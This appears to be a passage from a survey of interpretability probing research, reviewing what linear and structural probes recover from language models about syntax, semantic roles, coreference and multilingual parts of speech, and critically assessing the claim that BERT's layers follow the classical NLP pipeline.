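A structural probe learns to reproduce one annotation scheme, but its distances may also vary in ways that the scheme doesn't predict. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (Chen and Chin, 2026) used this possible variation to test an idea from minimalist syntax, a theory developed by Noam Chomsky. In this theory, the grammar builds a sentence in stages called phases, and most of a phase becomes inaccessible to later operations once it is complete. The probe learns from Universal Dependencies, an annotation scheme that has no phases.

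They compared the distance between the second subject and its verb in three kinds of question:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

In the analysis the researchers intend, the pronoun and the verb are one link apart in "him eat", "him to eat" and "he ate". The researchers trained probes on 13 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Compared with "him eat", the predicted distance was longer for "him to eat" and shorter for "he ate". Both differences appeared in most layers of all 13 models. They were typically 0.1 to 0.3, on distances of around 2 to 3.

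The extra word "to" could explain the longer distance but not the shorter one, because "he ate" and "him eat" are both adjacent pairs. Chen and Chin argue that the clause "he ate" forms a phase containing both words, which draws their vectors together. This assumes that words in the same phase have more similar vectors, which phase theory itself doesn't claim. Their analysis also places a phase boundary between the two words, which should push their vectors apart, and the theory doesn't determine which effect is larger.

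They tested some simpler explanations. The main verb's meaning is not responsible, because the ordering stayed the same in every model when "expect" was used in both "What did she expect he ate?" and "What did she expect him to eat?" "He" and "ate" could also be closer because "he" has subject form and "ate" has a tense, so they replaced the model's internal vector for the main verb and left the words unchanged. The distance between subject and verb moved as predicted, in both directions of replacement, in 10 of the 13 models.

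The annotation may offer a simpler explanation. Chen and Chin mention an alternative analysis in which "him" is the object of "expect". Under that analysis, "him" would be two links from "eat", while "he" would still be one link from "ate". They used an automatic parser to check that the distance was constant across the questions, but how the probe's training treebank annotates such sentences matters more. If the treebank often treats "him" as an object, the probe learned from those labels to put "he" closer to "ate" than "him" to "eat". This would be easy to check in the treebank, and until someone does, the case for phases is weaker than the agreement among 13 models suggests.

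### Languages other than English

The results above are all for English, but similar probes also work well for parts of speech and dependency labels in other languages. Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023), in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, probed XLM-R, a BERT-like model trained on 100 languages. The table gives accuracy in percent. For dependency labels, the probe was given the head word.

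| Language | Parts of speech | Dependency labels |
|---|---|---|
| English | 95.5 | 91.4 |
| Italian | 97.4 | 93.9 |
| Greek | 97.9 | 94.8 |

The treebanks contain different texts, so the higher scores for Italian and Greek don't mean that XLM-R represents them better.

Starace and colleagues also tested whether related categories share parts of the vectors. They averaged the vectors of words that the probe tagged as auxiliaries, such as "has" in "has spilled", and subtracted this average from the vectors of verbs. In RoBERTa, an English model, this lowered accuracy on verbs by 53%. Subtracting the verb average from auxiliaries lowered accuracy on auxiliaries by only 11%, and subtracting random vectors had little effect. In XLM-R, related tags overlapped similarly in all three languages, and an average computed in one language worked roughly as well in another. XLM-R therefore seems to represent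 parts of speech partly in the same way across languages.

This kind of sharing should matter most for languages with little training text. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, probed seven multilingual models for parts of speech in Swahili, Igbo, Hausa, Luganda, isiXhosa and Naija Pidgin. To correct for what the probe could memorize, they subtracted its accuracy on random labels from its accuracy on real ones. The difference was positive at every layer of every model for all the languages except Igbo.

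Lack of text doesn't fully explain why Igbo is the exception. Aduah and Meyer estimate the available data from a large web corpus, which has 90 million tokens of Igbo, 60 million of isiXhosa and none of Luganda or Naija Pidgin. They argue that the models saw few languages related to Igbo, whereas training on other Bantu languages such as Swahili helped with Luganda and isiXhosa. But earlier systems trained specifically to tag this dataset also did worst on Igbo, so the Igbo data may be harder to tag.

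Further training on African languages helped. AfroXLMR, a version of XLM-R adapted to 17 African languages, generally scored higher than the original, and its large version reached reasonable scores for Igbo in its deeper layers. Another version, adapted to isiXhosa and three closely related languages, did best on isiXhosa. The adapted models keep XLM-R's architecture, so these gains must come from what they learned in the additional training.

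## What probes recover about entities, semantic roles and coreference

Probes on contextual vectors also predict semantic labels well when the annotation supplies the spans, but the benefit of context varies much more across these tasks than across syntactic ones. The table gives F1 scores from Tenney and colleagues. Each pair lists the score of the lexical baseline, which uses context-free vectors, and then the score of the probe on a mix of the encoder's layers. The last column shows what share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score the larger BERT closes.

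| What the probe labels | ELMo | Larger BERT | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 92.0 → 95.6 | 91.8 → 96.5 | 57% |
| Core semantic roles | 73.6 → 92.6 | 76.3 → 94.6 | 77% |
| Non-core semantic roles | 75.4 → 84.1 | 76.9 → 86.9 | 43% |
| Proto-roles (SPR1) | 80.1 → 84.8 | 79.6 → 85.8 | 30% |
| Proto-roles (SPR2) | 82.1 → 83.1 | 81.6 → 84.1 | 14% |
| Relations | 55.7 → 77.8 | 56.2 → 82.4 | 60% |
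| Coreference (OntoNotes) | 75.3 → 84.0 | 75.7 → 91.4 | 65% |
| Coreference (hard pronouns) | 54.3 → 53.5 | 53.0 → 61.4 | 18% |

Tenney and colleagues concluded that contextual vectors encode syntax more than higher-level meaning. ELMo's results fit that conclusion, since it closes 69% of the gap on dependencies but only 35% on OntoNotes coreference. The results for the larger BERT fit less well, since it closes 65% of the gap on coreference and 58% on constituents, a purely syntactic task. The semantic tasks also differ too much for a single conclusion about all of them to be very informative.

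### Entities and relations

ELMo adds only about 3.5 points to the entity score, mainly because the words alone are enough to score 92.0. "Marco" is nearly always a person, and "165 yuan" is always money. Even so, ELMo removes 44% of the remaining errors.

Some of the gain from context may come from the general topic of the sentence. Tenney and colleagues added a bag of words, an unordered record of the words in the sentence, to the lexical baseline. On entities, this captured 20% to 50% of the gain, depending on the encoder. In the sentence about Disney, for example, the word "brand" makes an organization more likely than a person, wherever it appears.

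The bag of words accounts for even more of ELMo's gain on relations, over 70%. In "Soup caused the stain", the probe receives the vectors for "soup" and "stain" but not the one for "caused", so the baseline has to predict the relation from two nouns. It scores 55.7, and ELMo raises this by 22.1 points, its largest gain on any semantic task. ELMo's vector for "stain" could provide most of that gain just by indicating that "caused" is somewhere in the sentence. The gain therefore may not show that ELMo represents causes and effects, even though the task was meant to require reasoning about meaning.

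The probe also has to predict the direction of the relation, which it could often guess without word order. In one of the dataset's sentences, "The burst has been caused by water hammer pressure", the effect comes before the cause, but the words "been", "caused" and "by" suggest a passive even in an unordered list. Less than a third of the gain, under seven points, therefore needs an explanation other than a bag of words, though this doesn't prove that ELMo's vectors work like one.

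### Core roles and grammar

PropBank, the scheme behind the semantic roles in OntoNotes, uses numbered core roles such as ARG0 and ARG1 for the main participants in an event, and non-core roles for negation and circumstances such as cause, purpose and time. The probe does about equally well on both kinds from words alone. Context from ELMo adds 19.0 points on core roles but only 8.8 on non-core roles.

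Tenney and colleagues attribute the difference to syntax. In an active sentence, the agent is usually the subject and the patient the object. If an encoder marks "the waiter" as the subject of "spilled", a probe can therefore usually label it ARG0, even if the encoder represents nothing about who caused the spill. Non-core roles depend less on grammatical position. "Since he slipped" could give a cause or a time, and its position after the verb doesn't show which.

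A model using a window of two words on each side reached 80% to 90% of ELMo's performance on core roles, much as it did on dependencies. The window models fell further behind ELMo on non-core roles, so more of what ELMo adds there seems to come from distant words.

The two groups of roles also differ in ways unrelated to syntax. The probe has 170,000 training items for the 21 non-core labels and 411,000 for the 6 core labels. A fairer comparison would use equal amounts of training data, which might narrow the difference in results, though 170,000 items is already a lot for a probe of this size.

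### Telling a role from a position

To find out whether a probe recovers the agent or only the subject, a researcher needs sentences in which they are different phrases. The passive provides them:

- The waiter spilled the soup.
- The soup was spilled by the waiter.

The waiter is the agent in both sentences, but the soup is the subject of the passive one. A probe that labels every subject as the agent therefore gets the passive wrong. However, a probe could get both sentences right just by learning that a waiter is a more likely agent than soup. Removing that cue requires sentences in which both participants are equally plausible agents.

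| Sentence | Position of the waiter | Role of the waiter |
|---|---|---|
| The waiter pushed the cook | before the verb | agent |
| The waiter was pushed by the cook | before the verb | patient |
| The cook pushed the waiter | after the verb | patient |
| The cook was pushed by the waiter | after the verb | agent |

A probe that relies only on position, or only on the word "waiter", gets half of these right. A probe could still get them all right by combining the waiter's position with the passive form of the verb, even if the encoder never combined them. A stricter test is to train the probe on active sentences and test it on passives. If it still finds the agents in the passives, the vectors must share something across the two constructions that doesn't depend on being the subject.

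With a left-to-right model, a probe on "The waiter" and "pushed" can distinguish the first two sentences only by the vector for "pushed".

Ordinary text contains too few hard cases, such as passives, to show whether a probe relies on position. If nine out of ten clauses with an agent and a patient were active, labelling every subject as the agent would be right 90% of the time. The vectors could therefore represent subjects and objects but not agents and patients, and a probe could still score highly on core roles in OntoNotes.

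### Reversible sentences in newer models

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, make this objection to earlier probing work, including edge probing, and test models on reversible sentences instead. They started from 94 sentences like "The lawyer saved the author" and compared each with two variants:

- The author was saved by the lawyer (same roles, different grammar)
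- The author saved the lawyer (opposite roles, same grammar)

In BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Persimmon, the original sentence's vector was more similar to that of the sentence with opposite roles than to that of the sentence with the same roles. The 117 people who rated the sentences judged the one with the same roles more similar. So grammar affects the models' sentence vectors more than roles do. But the sentence with opposite roles contains exactly the same words as the original, and overall similarity depends on the whole vector, so role information could be present in a small part of it and barely affect the result.

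A second experiment looked for such a part. Denning and colleagues wrote 1,200 sentences about giving, using 12 constructions that ranged from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man". They trained a linear classifier to predict whether two sentences had the same giver and recipient. They trained it on ten constructions and tested it on the other two, so that it could not rely on a pattern that holds in only one construction.

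Accuracy was mostly below 60%, with chance at 50%. The best result came from a middle layer of GPT-2, but accuracy there ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which constructions were held out. The accuracy of a classifier that had detected a general representation of roles would not vary so much.

BERT's attention weights gave a better result. Using the weights between the verb and the nouns in each sentence, the classifier reached 79% with the best attention head. (A head is one of several attention operations that run in parallel within a layer.) In that head, the verb attended more to the agent than to the patient in most constructions, whichever was the subject.

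These findings don't contradict the high scores from edge probing, because the sentence vectors came from a single token, the opening marker in BERT and the full stop in the other models. The classifier had to recover the roles from a summary of the whole sentence. The attention analysis used weights between words that the researchers had picked out, which may explain part of its advantage. Denning and colleagues leave the vectors of other tokens largely to future work. A natural next experiment would be to train a span probe on "gave" and "the man" in some constructions and test it on others.

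### What training adds in small models

Griffiths and Musolesi used their question-based test to measure how much role information a left-to-right model acquires from predicting words. They trained four models on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia and scored the predicted answers by their word-overlap F1 with the correct answers.

| Parameters, without token vectors | Untrained layers | Trained layers, frozen | Fine-tuned |
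|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 |

Training on text adds 12 to 19 points over untrained layers of the same size. Fine-tuning on the questions adds another 8 to 21 points, and in the two larger models it adds more than the original training did. Either the frozen vectors lack much of the role information, or they hold it in a form that a linear probe can't extract.

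The scores are far below those from edge probing because the probe also has to find the answer. Since the token vectors remain trainable in the frozen condition, Griffiths and Musolesi also ran a stricter version in which only the vector for the marker between question and sentence could change. The trained layers then had a statistically significant advantage at the two largest sizes. This suggests that models learn something about roles from word prediction. However, the test doesn't separate agents from subjects, and all four models are tiny by current standards.

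Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, studied models with up to a billion parameters on pairs of sentence openings, such as "The courier delivered the package to the", which leads to "office", and "The courier delivered the package with the", which leads to "truck". They searched for the model components responsible for the difference. The eight roles they tested include goal, instrument and time, but not agent or patient. The preposition largely indicates the role in these sentences, so the results provide little evidence about how a model assigns roles when word order is the main cue.

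### One sentence, several sets of roles

So far, a "semantic role" has mostly meant a PropBank label, but linguists disagree about which roles exist. The table shows three schemes applied to "The waiter bought soup from the cook".

| Participant | PropBank | VerbNet | FrameNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| the waiter | ARG0 | Agent | Buyer |
| soup | ARG1 | Theme | Goods |
| the cook | ARG2 | Source | Seller |

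PropBank's numbered roles are less specific than the roles in VerbNet or FrameNet. ARG0 and ARG1 have similar meanings across verbs, but the meaning of the higher numbers depends on the verb. VerbNet groups verbs that behave alike grammatically and uses about 30 roles with general definitions. FrameNet groups words by the kind of situation they describe and gives each situation its own roles. In both "The waiter bought soup from the cook" and "The cook sold soup to the waiter", FrameNet labels the waiter as the buyer, but PropBank labels the waiter ARG0 in the first sentence and the cook ARG0 in the second.

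Kuznetsov and Gurevych tested whether the choice of scheme affects probing results. They used English and German corpora in which the same sentences have all three sets of labels, so that differences between texts wouldn't be mixed with differences between schemes. They probed the smaller multilingual BERT for core roles only. The table gives the number of labels and the accuracy on development data.

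| Scheme | English labels | English accuracy | German labels | German accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PropBank | 5 | 96% | 10 | 71% |
| VerbNet | 23 | 94% | 29 | 73% |
| FrameNet | 189 | 92% | 300 | 59% |

In English, the score drops by only four points when the number of labels rises from 5 to 189. Identifying the verb probably helps the probe a lot, because only a few of the 189 roles are plausible with a given verb, such as "bought". Kuznetsov and Gurevych attribute the lower German scores to having less than a quarter as much training data.

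The probes weight layers separately for the verb and the argument. For the argument, such as "the waiter", the weights resembled those of a dependency probe under all three schemes. For the verb, the English PropBank probe gave most weight to the layers useful for dependencies, while the VerbNet and FrameNet probes gave more to lower layers, which are useful for identifying the word itself. This makes sense, since a probe can't distinguish "Buyer" from "Seller" without information about the verb's meaning.

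German PropBank was an exception. It uses the same kind of numbered labels as English PropBank, but the probe's weights for the verb looked like those for VerbNet and FrameNet. This seems to be because the German labels were converted semi-automatically from FrameNet-style annotation. They are consistent within each FrameNet situation rather than across all verbs, so the verb's meaning is useful for predicting them.

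Probing BERT with English PropBank alone could suggest that it handles semantic roles in its syntactic layers, but probing the same English sentences with the other schemes gives a different result for the verb. Researchers should therefore name the scheme when they report where a model represents "semantic roles", and ideally their conclusions should hold for more than one.

### Proto-roles

Proto-role labeling avoids the choice between role lists by labeling properties directly, such as whether the waiter was aware of the event. Tenney and colleagues found that context helped little. ELMo improved the score by 4.7 points on one dataset and 1.0 on the other, where the uncertainty is about one point either way. Many of the properties are predictable from the words alone, since waiters are usually capable of awareness and soup never is. This leaves less for context to add, but baseline scores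 of around 80 still leave plenty of room for improvement.

Kuznetsov and Gurevych reached a more positive conclusion. They trained a separate probe for each of 11 properties to predict the annotators' ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. The mean squared error ranged from 0.47 for being sentient to 1.29 for existing as a physical object, and they took the lower errors as evidence that BERT encodes proto-roles. These errors are hard to interpret without knowing how well a constant guess would do, because always guessing the average also gives a low error when nearly all the ratings for a property are the same.

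Their layer weights are more informative. For several properties typical of agents, the weights for the argument resembled those of the dependency probe. Most of these properties are also strongly associated with being the subject, so this result is ambiguous in the same way as the result for core roles.

Scores for proto-roles also depend on how researchers treat questions that don't apply. Spaulding, Ahmed and Martin (2025), in *On the Role of Semantic Proto-roles in Semantic Analysis*, note that earlier studies, including Tenney and colleagues', counted "inapplicable" as false. When Spaulding and colleagues asked GPT-4o the questions directly, it scored an F1 of 61.3 on SPR1 with this convention and 81.1 without the inapplicable cases. A trained probe can learn the convention from its training examples, but a model answering without examples can't, so the larger BERT's 85.8 on the same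 dataset isn't evidence that it represents proto-roles better than GPT-4o does.

Spaulding and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's answers with one another. GPT-4o gave the label ARG0 to 90.5% of the participants it judged to have instigated an event, and ARG1 to 79.2% of those it judged to have changed possession. These answers fit the theory that agents and patients are bundles of such properties. But both sets of answers came from the same model, so the agreement would be just as high if they contained matching mistakes. The comparison also covers only what the model writes, so it doesn't show which vectors, if any, hold the properties.

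### Coreference and the hard pronouns

The choice of encoder matters most for coreference. Tenney and colleagues report OntoNotes scores of 84.0 for ELMo, 86.3 for GPT, 90.2 for the smaller BERT and 91.4 for the larger one, which makes over 40% fewer errors than ELMo. The words alone give a score of about 75, probably because repeated names are easy to match, but linking "he" to "the waiter" requires information that isn't in the words.

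GPT did slightly worse than ELMo on most tasks, but better on coreference. The transformers' advantage may come from attention, which can connect two distant words in one step, while ELMo has to carry information through every word in between. Differences in training text are a less likely explanation, because when Tenney and colleagues retrained GPT on ELMo's news corpus, its average score across all tasks rose by only 0.15 points.

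None of the encoders did well on the hard pronouns. Half of the pairs in this dataset are true, so random guessing would score about 50. ELMo scored 53.5 and the smaller BERT 54.9, both within the margin of error of their lexical baselines. The larger BERT averaged 61.4, but its five runs were a mix of scores in the mid-50s and the high 60s.

Each run used a different 80% of the small training set. A result that depends this much on the choice of examples can't show whether the vectors contain the information. It also doesn't show a limit on language models in general, since later models resolve most such pronouns when asked directly.

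### Which of the 2019 results have been retested

Later work supports the broad finding that training gives models information about semantic roles. The finding that context helps core roles about twice as much as non-core roles is less certain, because Kuznetsov and Gurevych used only core roles, and Griffiths and Musolesi give their main scores for all roles together. The proto-role tests used different measures, so it is hard to say whether the original gains were unusually small.

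Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues ran the widest retest for entities, relations and OntoNotes coreference in *Holmes*, a benchmark of 208 probing datasets. They reviewed 274 earlier studies and found that 72% of the tasks had been tried on BERT, but that the studies had almost entirely left out recent large models. They then probed 59 models, including versions of Llama 2 with up to 70 billion parameters.

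Their main measure is a win rate, the percentage of comparisons a model wins against other models. It rose with model size in the two families they examined most closely, Pythia and T5. Scores for word forms and syntax jumped at around half a billion parameters in Pythia and one billion in T5, then grew slowly. Scores for meaning and for discourse, which includes coreference, improved more steadily.

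Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised the win rate by an average of 10 points for word forms and 5 for syntax, but lowered it by 3 for meaning and 1 for discourse. For meaning, the change ranged from a 13-point loss for one tuned version of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 to a 6-point gain for FLAN-UL2. The training data and method therefore seem to matter more than whether a model was instruction-tuned.

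Among models with up to 220 million parameters, those that read in both directions had a win rate of 52%, compared with 21% for left-to-right models. Waldis and colleagues attribute the gap to left-to-right models not seeing later context. The gap may also arise partly because they probed only the last layer, which in a left-to-right model may be specialized for predicting the next token.

Holmes also can't show how individual 2019 results have changed, because its published comparisons average over large groups of tasks. Entities, semantic roles, proto-roles and relations belong to a group of 67 datasets that also covers sentiment, metaphor and verb tense. Coreference is in a group of 28, most of which concern how the parts of a text relate to each other. A model could improve greatly at coreference and still have a lower average for the group. Zhou and colleagues give separate scores for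 each edge-probing task, but they represent each span by its first token, which puts left-to-right models at a disadvantage. Running the original tasks on current models, with scores for each label and a fair way of pooling spans, would show more than either study can.

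## Finding the layers where structure appears

Natural language processing (NLP) software used to work in stages. One program tagged the parts of speech, a second used the tags to parse the sentence, and later programs picked out names, assigned semantic roles and matched pronouns with what they referred to. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) asked whether BERT's layers follow the same order. They ran the eight edge-probing tasks on different layers and concluded that, on average, the layers do follow it. The strength of this evidence depends on how each task is assigned to a layer.

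### Two measures of depth

The first measure uses the weights that a probe learns when it mixes an encoder's layers into one vector per token. If s(ℓ) is the weight on layer ℓ, the centre of gravity is

centre of gravity = Σ ℓ · s(ℓ),

with the sum running from layer 0 to the top. For example, weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on layers 0 to 3 give 0 + 0.2 + 0.6 + 1.2 = 2.0. Tenney and colleagues take a higher value to mean that higher layers hold the information the task needs.

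The second measure, the expected layer, uses scores instead of weights. For each task they trained a series of probes. The first gets only the context-free vectors at layer 0, the next gets a mix of layers 0 and 1, and the last gets a mix of all the layers, which makes 25 probes per task for the larger BERT. The gain at a layer is the rise in score when the probe gets that layer too:

Δ(ℓ) = score(ℓ) − score(ℓ−1).

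The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by these gains:

expected layer = Σ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ),

with both sums starting at layer 1. Suppose an encoder has three layers and the four probes score 60, 75, 85 and 90.

| Layer | Score | Gain | Layer × gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | | |
| 1 | 75 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 85 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | | 30 | 50 |

The expected layer is 50/30, or 1.67.

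Each probe in Tenney and colleagues' series has access to everything the previous one had. They chose this over the simpler method of probing each layer separately and picking the best, because information about a span may be split between layers and because an encoder can discard information in later layers.

The expected layer doesn't depend on the score at layer 0 or on the errors that remain at the top. Scores of 90, 91.5, 92.5 and 93 also give 1.67, although the encoder adds only 3 points instead of 30. This matters when comparing tasks, because context raises the score much less on entities than on relations. The expected layer for entities therefore describes only the small minority of examples that the probe can't label correctly from the words alone.

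### The order in BERT

In the larger BERT, Tenney and colleagues found that parts of speech appeared earliest on both measures, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The smaller BERT showed the same general order, and each task appeared at about the same fraction of the model's depth.

In their abstract, they also place entities between parsing and semantic roles, but the evidence for this is mixed. The probe labeled many entities correctly with just layer 1, which makes the expected layer low, and then kept improving slightly up to the higher layers. Tenney and colleagues suggest that the later gains come from fine distinctions, such as whether a name refers to an organization or a political territory.

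Syntactic information was easier to locate than semantic information. The layer weights for syntactic tasks tended to be high on a few layers and low elsewhere. For relations and proto-roles, the weights were nearly equal and the scores rose gradually through almost all the layers. Tenney and colleagues leave open whether BERT represents these properties poorly or whether semantic information is just harder to locate in particular layers. The centre of gravity is uninformative for such tasks because equal weights on layers 0 to 24 give 12 wherever the information is.

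The two measures also place the tasks at different depths. In the larger BERT, the biggest gains mostly came in layers 1 to 7, while the layer weights were highest in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to examples that a probe can guess from shallow patterns. The weights tended to peak at or just above the last layer that improved the score. The expected layer therefore indicates roughly how much of the encoder a typical example needs, and the centre of gravity indicates which layers are most useful to a probe that can use them all, so neither is simply the layer where BERT performs the task.

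The order isn't universal. In ELMo, which has only two recurrent layers, the first was the most informative for all eight tasks. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) tested four tasks on a Dutch BERT and multilingual BERT and found roughly the same order in both. However, the most informative layers were consistently earlier in the multilingual model, and a closer analysis of part-of-speech tagging cast doubt on how neat the order is.

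### Sentences that break the order

Tenney and colleagues also tracked how predictions for single sentences changed across the layers of the smaller BERT. One sentence began "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits". Using only the lower layers, the entity probe labelled "toronto" as a territory, the category that includes cities. With a few more layers, the semantic-role probe labelled it ARG1, the thing that got "smoked". After that, the entity label changed to organization, which is correct because "toronto" is a sports team here. In a strict pipeline, entity labels are assigned before roles, so a role can't lead to a new entity label.

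Another sentence began "china today blacked out a cnn interview". At first the probes labelled "today" as a common noun, a date and an expression of time. With more layers, "china today" became a proper noun and an organization, namely a television network, and then the agent of "blacked out". (The researchers used a version of BERT that converts all text to lower case, so the capital letter that would have marked "Today" as part of a name was missing.)

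Tenney and colleagues describe the first case as the model resolving the role and then revising the entity type. The evidence for this is weak, because the entity and role predictions come from separately trained probes. The predictions show which label became readable first, not whether BERT used one to work out the other. The word "playoffs" might have affected both, with the entity information taking more layers to build up. The examples also come from sentences chosen because the probes' predictions were uncertain for more than one label, so they can't show how often the order doesn't hold.

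### Late, or just spread out?

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) argue in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* that the widely accepted pipeline claim never had conclusive support. They first measured how closely each of the two averages follows the pipeline order of the tasks. The correlation was very strong for the expected layer (r = 0.933, p = 0.0005) but weak for the centre of gravity (r = 0.319, p = 0.44). Unrelated numbers would produce a correlation at least as strong as the second one 44% of the time.

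The second result is less damaging than it looks, because the weak correlation probably has more to do with proto-roles and relations than with the five tasks whose order Tenney and colleagues stated in their results. The p-values imply that the correlations cover all eight tasks. Niu and colleagues list proto-roles and relations at the end of the pipeline, but these are the two tasks with nearly equal weights across layers, so their centres of gravity should be close to 12 wherever the information is.

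Niu and colleagues also object to averaging layer numbers, because the numbers only put the layers in order. Averaging treats the step from layer 1 to layer 2 as equal to the step from layer 20 to layer 21. Suppose one task's whole gain comes at layer 5, while another's comes half at layer 1 and half at layer 10. Their expected layers are 5 and 5.5. But if each layer after the fifth does only half as much processing as the earlier ones, layer 10 has an effective depth of 7.5. The second task's expected layer then falls to 4.25, and the order reverses. The order is safe from this problem only if, at every layer, the earlier task has reached a larger share of its total gain than the later one.

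Falling scores can also distort the expected layer. Scores often drop from one probe to the next, even though each probe has access to everything the previous one had. Tenney and colleagues attribute the drops to irrelevant information in the added layers that makes the probe overfit, especially in the last one or two layers. In the example with scores of 60, 75, 85 and 90, a fourth layer that lowered the score to 88 would lower the expected layer from 1.67 to 1.5, though nothing in the first three layers had changed.

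Every task makes its largest gain within the first four layers, and six of the eight make it in the first layer, which is the finding hardest to reconcile with a pipeline. A high expected layer comes from small gains that continue in later layers. Because the expected layer is an average, it can't distinguish these gains from a late start. For example, suppose one task gains a point at every layer of a 12-layer encoder, and another gains six points at layer 6 and six at layer 7. Both have an expected layer of 6.5, but only the second task's gains are concentrated in the middle of the encoder.

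The concentration of a task's gains in particular layers correlates with the pipeline order almost as strongly as the task's expected layer does (r = −0.869; gains are less concentrated for tasks later in the pipeline). Niu and colleagues conclude that the data fit another explanation equally well, in which BERT holds surface, syntactic and semantic information in all its layers, with the semantic information spread more evenly.

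For each task, they also ranked the layers by gain and scored how closely this ranking matched the layers' order from bottom to top. A score of 1 would mean that gains shrink steadily from the bottom layer to the top, and 0 would mean no pattern.

| Task | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.66 |
| Constituents | 0.41 |
| Dependencies | 0.49 |
| Entities | 0.38 |
| Semantic roles | 0.33 |
| Coreference | 0.43 |
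| Proto-roles | 0.37 |
| Relations | 0.26 |

All the scores are positive, so the gains tend to come early for every task, but less so for tasks later in the pipeline. The correlation with pipeline order is still strong (r = −0.793, p = 0.02), though Niu and colleagues stress that it is weaker than the correlation for spread. With only eight tasks, the difference between 0.793 and 0.869 is far too small to favour one account over the other. Niu and colleagues also go too far in saying that the last three tasks, which include coreference, can't be located at all. Tenney and colleagues contrast BERT with ELMo on this point, because ELMo's weights for coreference were only weakly concentrated.

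A weaker version of the task ordering therefore holds. A probe for parts of speech gets most of what it can use from BERT's first few layers, while probes for semantic tasks keep improving for longer as layers are added. This difference does not depend on averaging layer numbers, but it gives little reason to think that BERT finishes one kind of analysis before it starts the next.

### Distance as an explanation

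Tasks also differ in how far apart the relevant words are. In the waiter sentence, labelling "the soup" as a noun phrase involves two adjacent words, while linking "The waiter" to "he" involves a stretch of seven words. If an encoder needs more layers to connect distant words, coreference will appear in later layers for a reason unrelated to meaning.

In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) tested this on the smaller BERT with all the edge-probing tasks except part-of-speech tagging. They defined the context length of an example as the distance from the start of its first span to the end of its last. For coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations, the expected layer rose as they included longer examples.

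Length can even reverse the order of two tasks. The following numbers are invented and assume that short and long examples improve by the same total amount.

| Task | Expected layer, short examples | Expected layer, long examples | Share of long examples | Expected layer overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 3 | 6 | 90% | 5.7 |
| Entities | 4 | 7 | 10% | 4.3 |

Dependencies can appear in earlier layers than entities among examples of similar length but in later layers overall, if more of the dependency examples are long. Slobodkin and colleagues found this pattern in BERT, where dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities in every range of lengths. The order reversed when they compared only dependencies of length nine or more with entities of length three to five.

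By varying the mix of lengths separately for each task, Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks. Seven tasks can appear in 5,040 orders, so the results still rule out 96% of them and do not refute the pipeline. Some of the 196 rankings also need mixes of lengths that no ordinary text would have. A more realistic test gives both tasks in a pair the same mix, taken from one of them. In the cases the researchers highlight, this widened the gap between two tasks by as much as 1.24 layers or narrowed it by 0.73, and some pairs changed places. A difference of about one layer between two tasks therefore means little unless researchers have controlled for length.

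Distance has a similar effect within a single task. Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, hid the verb in each sentence. For each layer of the smaller BERT, they trained a classifier to predict from the vector at the verb's position whether the verb was singular or plural. The task gets harder when nouns of the opposite number stand between the subject and the verb, as "tables" does in "The waiter near the tables is tired". The table shows the scores for three of the layers.

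| Intervening nouns | Average distance in words | Layer 1 | Layer 5 | Layer 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 90.9 | 95.0 | 95.5 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 40.4 | 63.1 | 73.8 |
| 2 | 7.7 | 23.2 | 43.7 | 58.0 |
| 4 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 36.1 | 48.9 |

One layer is almost enough for the easy sentences. With four intervening nouns, the score at layer 1 is far below the 50 that guessing would give, presumably because the classifier relies on the wrong nouns. The score more than doubles by layer 9. The number of misleading nouns rises with the distance, so these results can't separate their effects. Agreement is a matter of grammar in both easy and hard sentences, but the hard ones still need the upper half of the encoder.

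*Derivational Probing* (2025) found a similar progression inside the dependency tree, with BERT building small syntactic structures before larger ones. Subject noun phrases, such as "the waiter", emerged in the lower layers, and the links between the main verb and its direct dependents, such as "spilled" and "waiter", formed in higher ones. Performance on a subject-verb agreement test also depended on the layer at which the larger structure formed. Here too, distance may be part of the explanation, since the links inside a noun phrase are usually shorter than the links to the main verb.

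If distance accounts for much of the order, the pipeline is a side effect of distance. Pronouns in real text tend to be far from what they refer to, so coreference will usually appear in later layers. But a coreference link between neighbouring words should be readable about as early as a dependency of the same length. Slobodkin and colleagues partly tested this by comparing tasks at matched lengths. They still found differences between some tasks, so distance is probably not the whole explanation.

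### Whole-sentence tasks, layer by layer

Jawahar and colleagues concluded that BERT's lowest layers hold surface features, its middle layers hold syntax, and its highest layers hold meaning. They based this mainly on the ten sentence-level tasks of Conneau and colleagues, which they ran on BERT's vector for the opening marker at each layer. The last column of the table lists the layers whose accuracy was within one percentage point of the best.

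| What the probe predicts | Type | Best layer | Accuracy | Layers within a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | surface | 3 | 96.2 | 2–3 |
| Which of 1,000 words it contains | surface | 4 | 69.8 | 4–5 |
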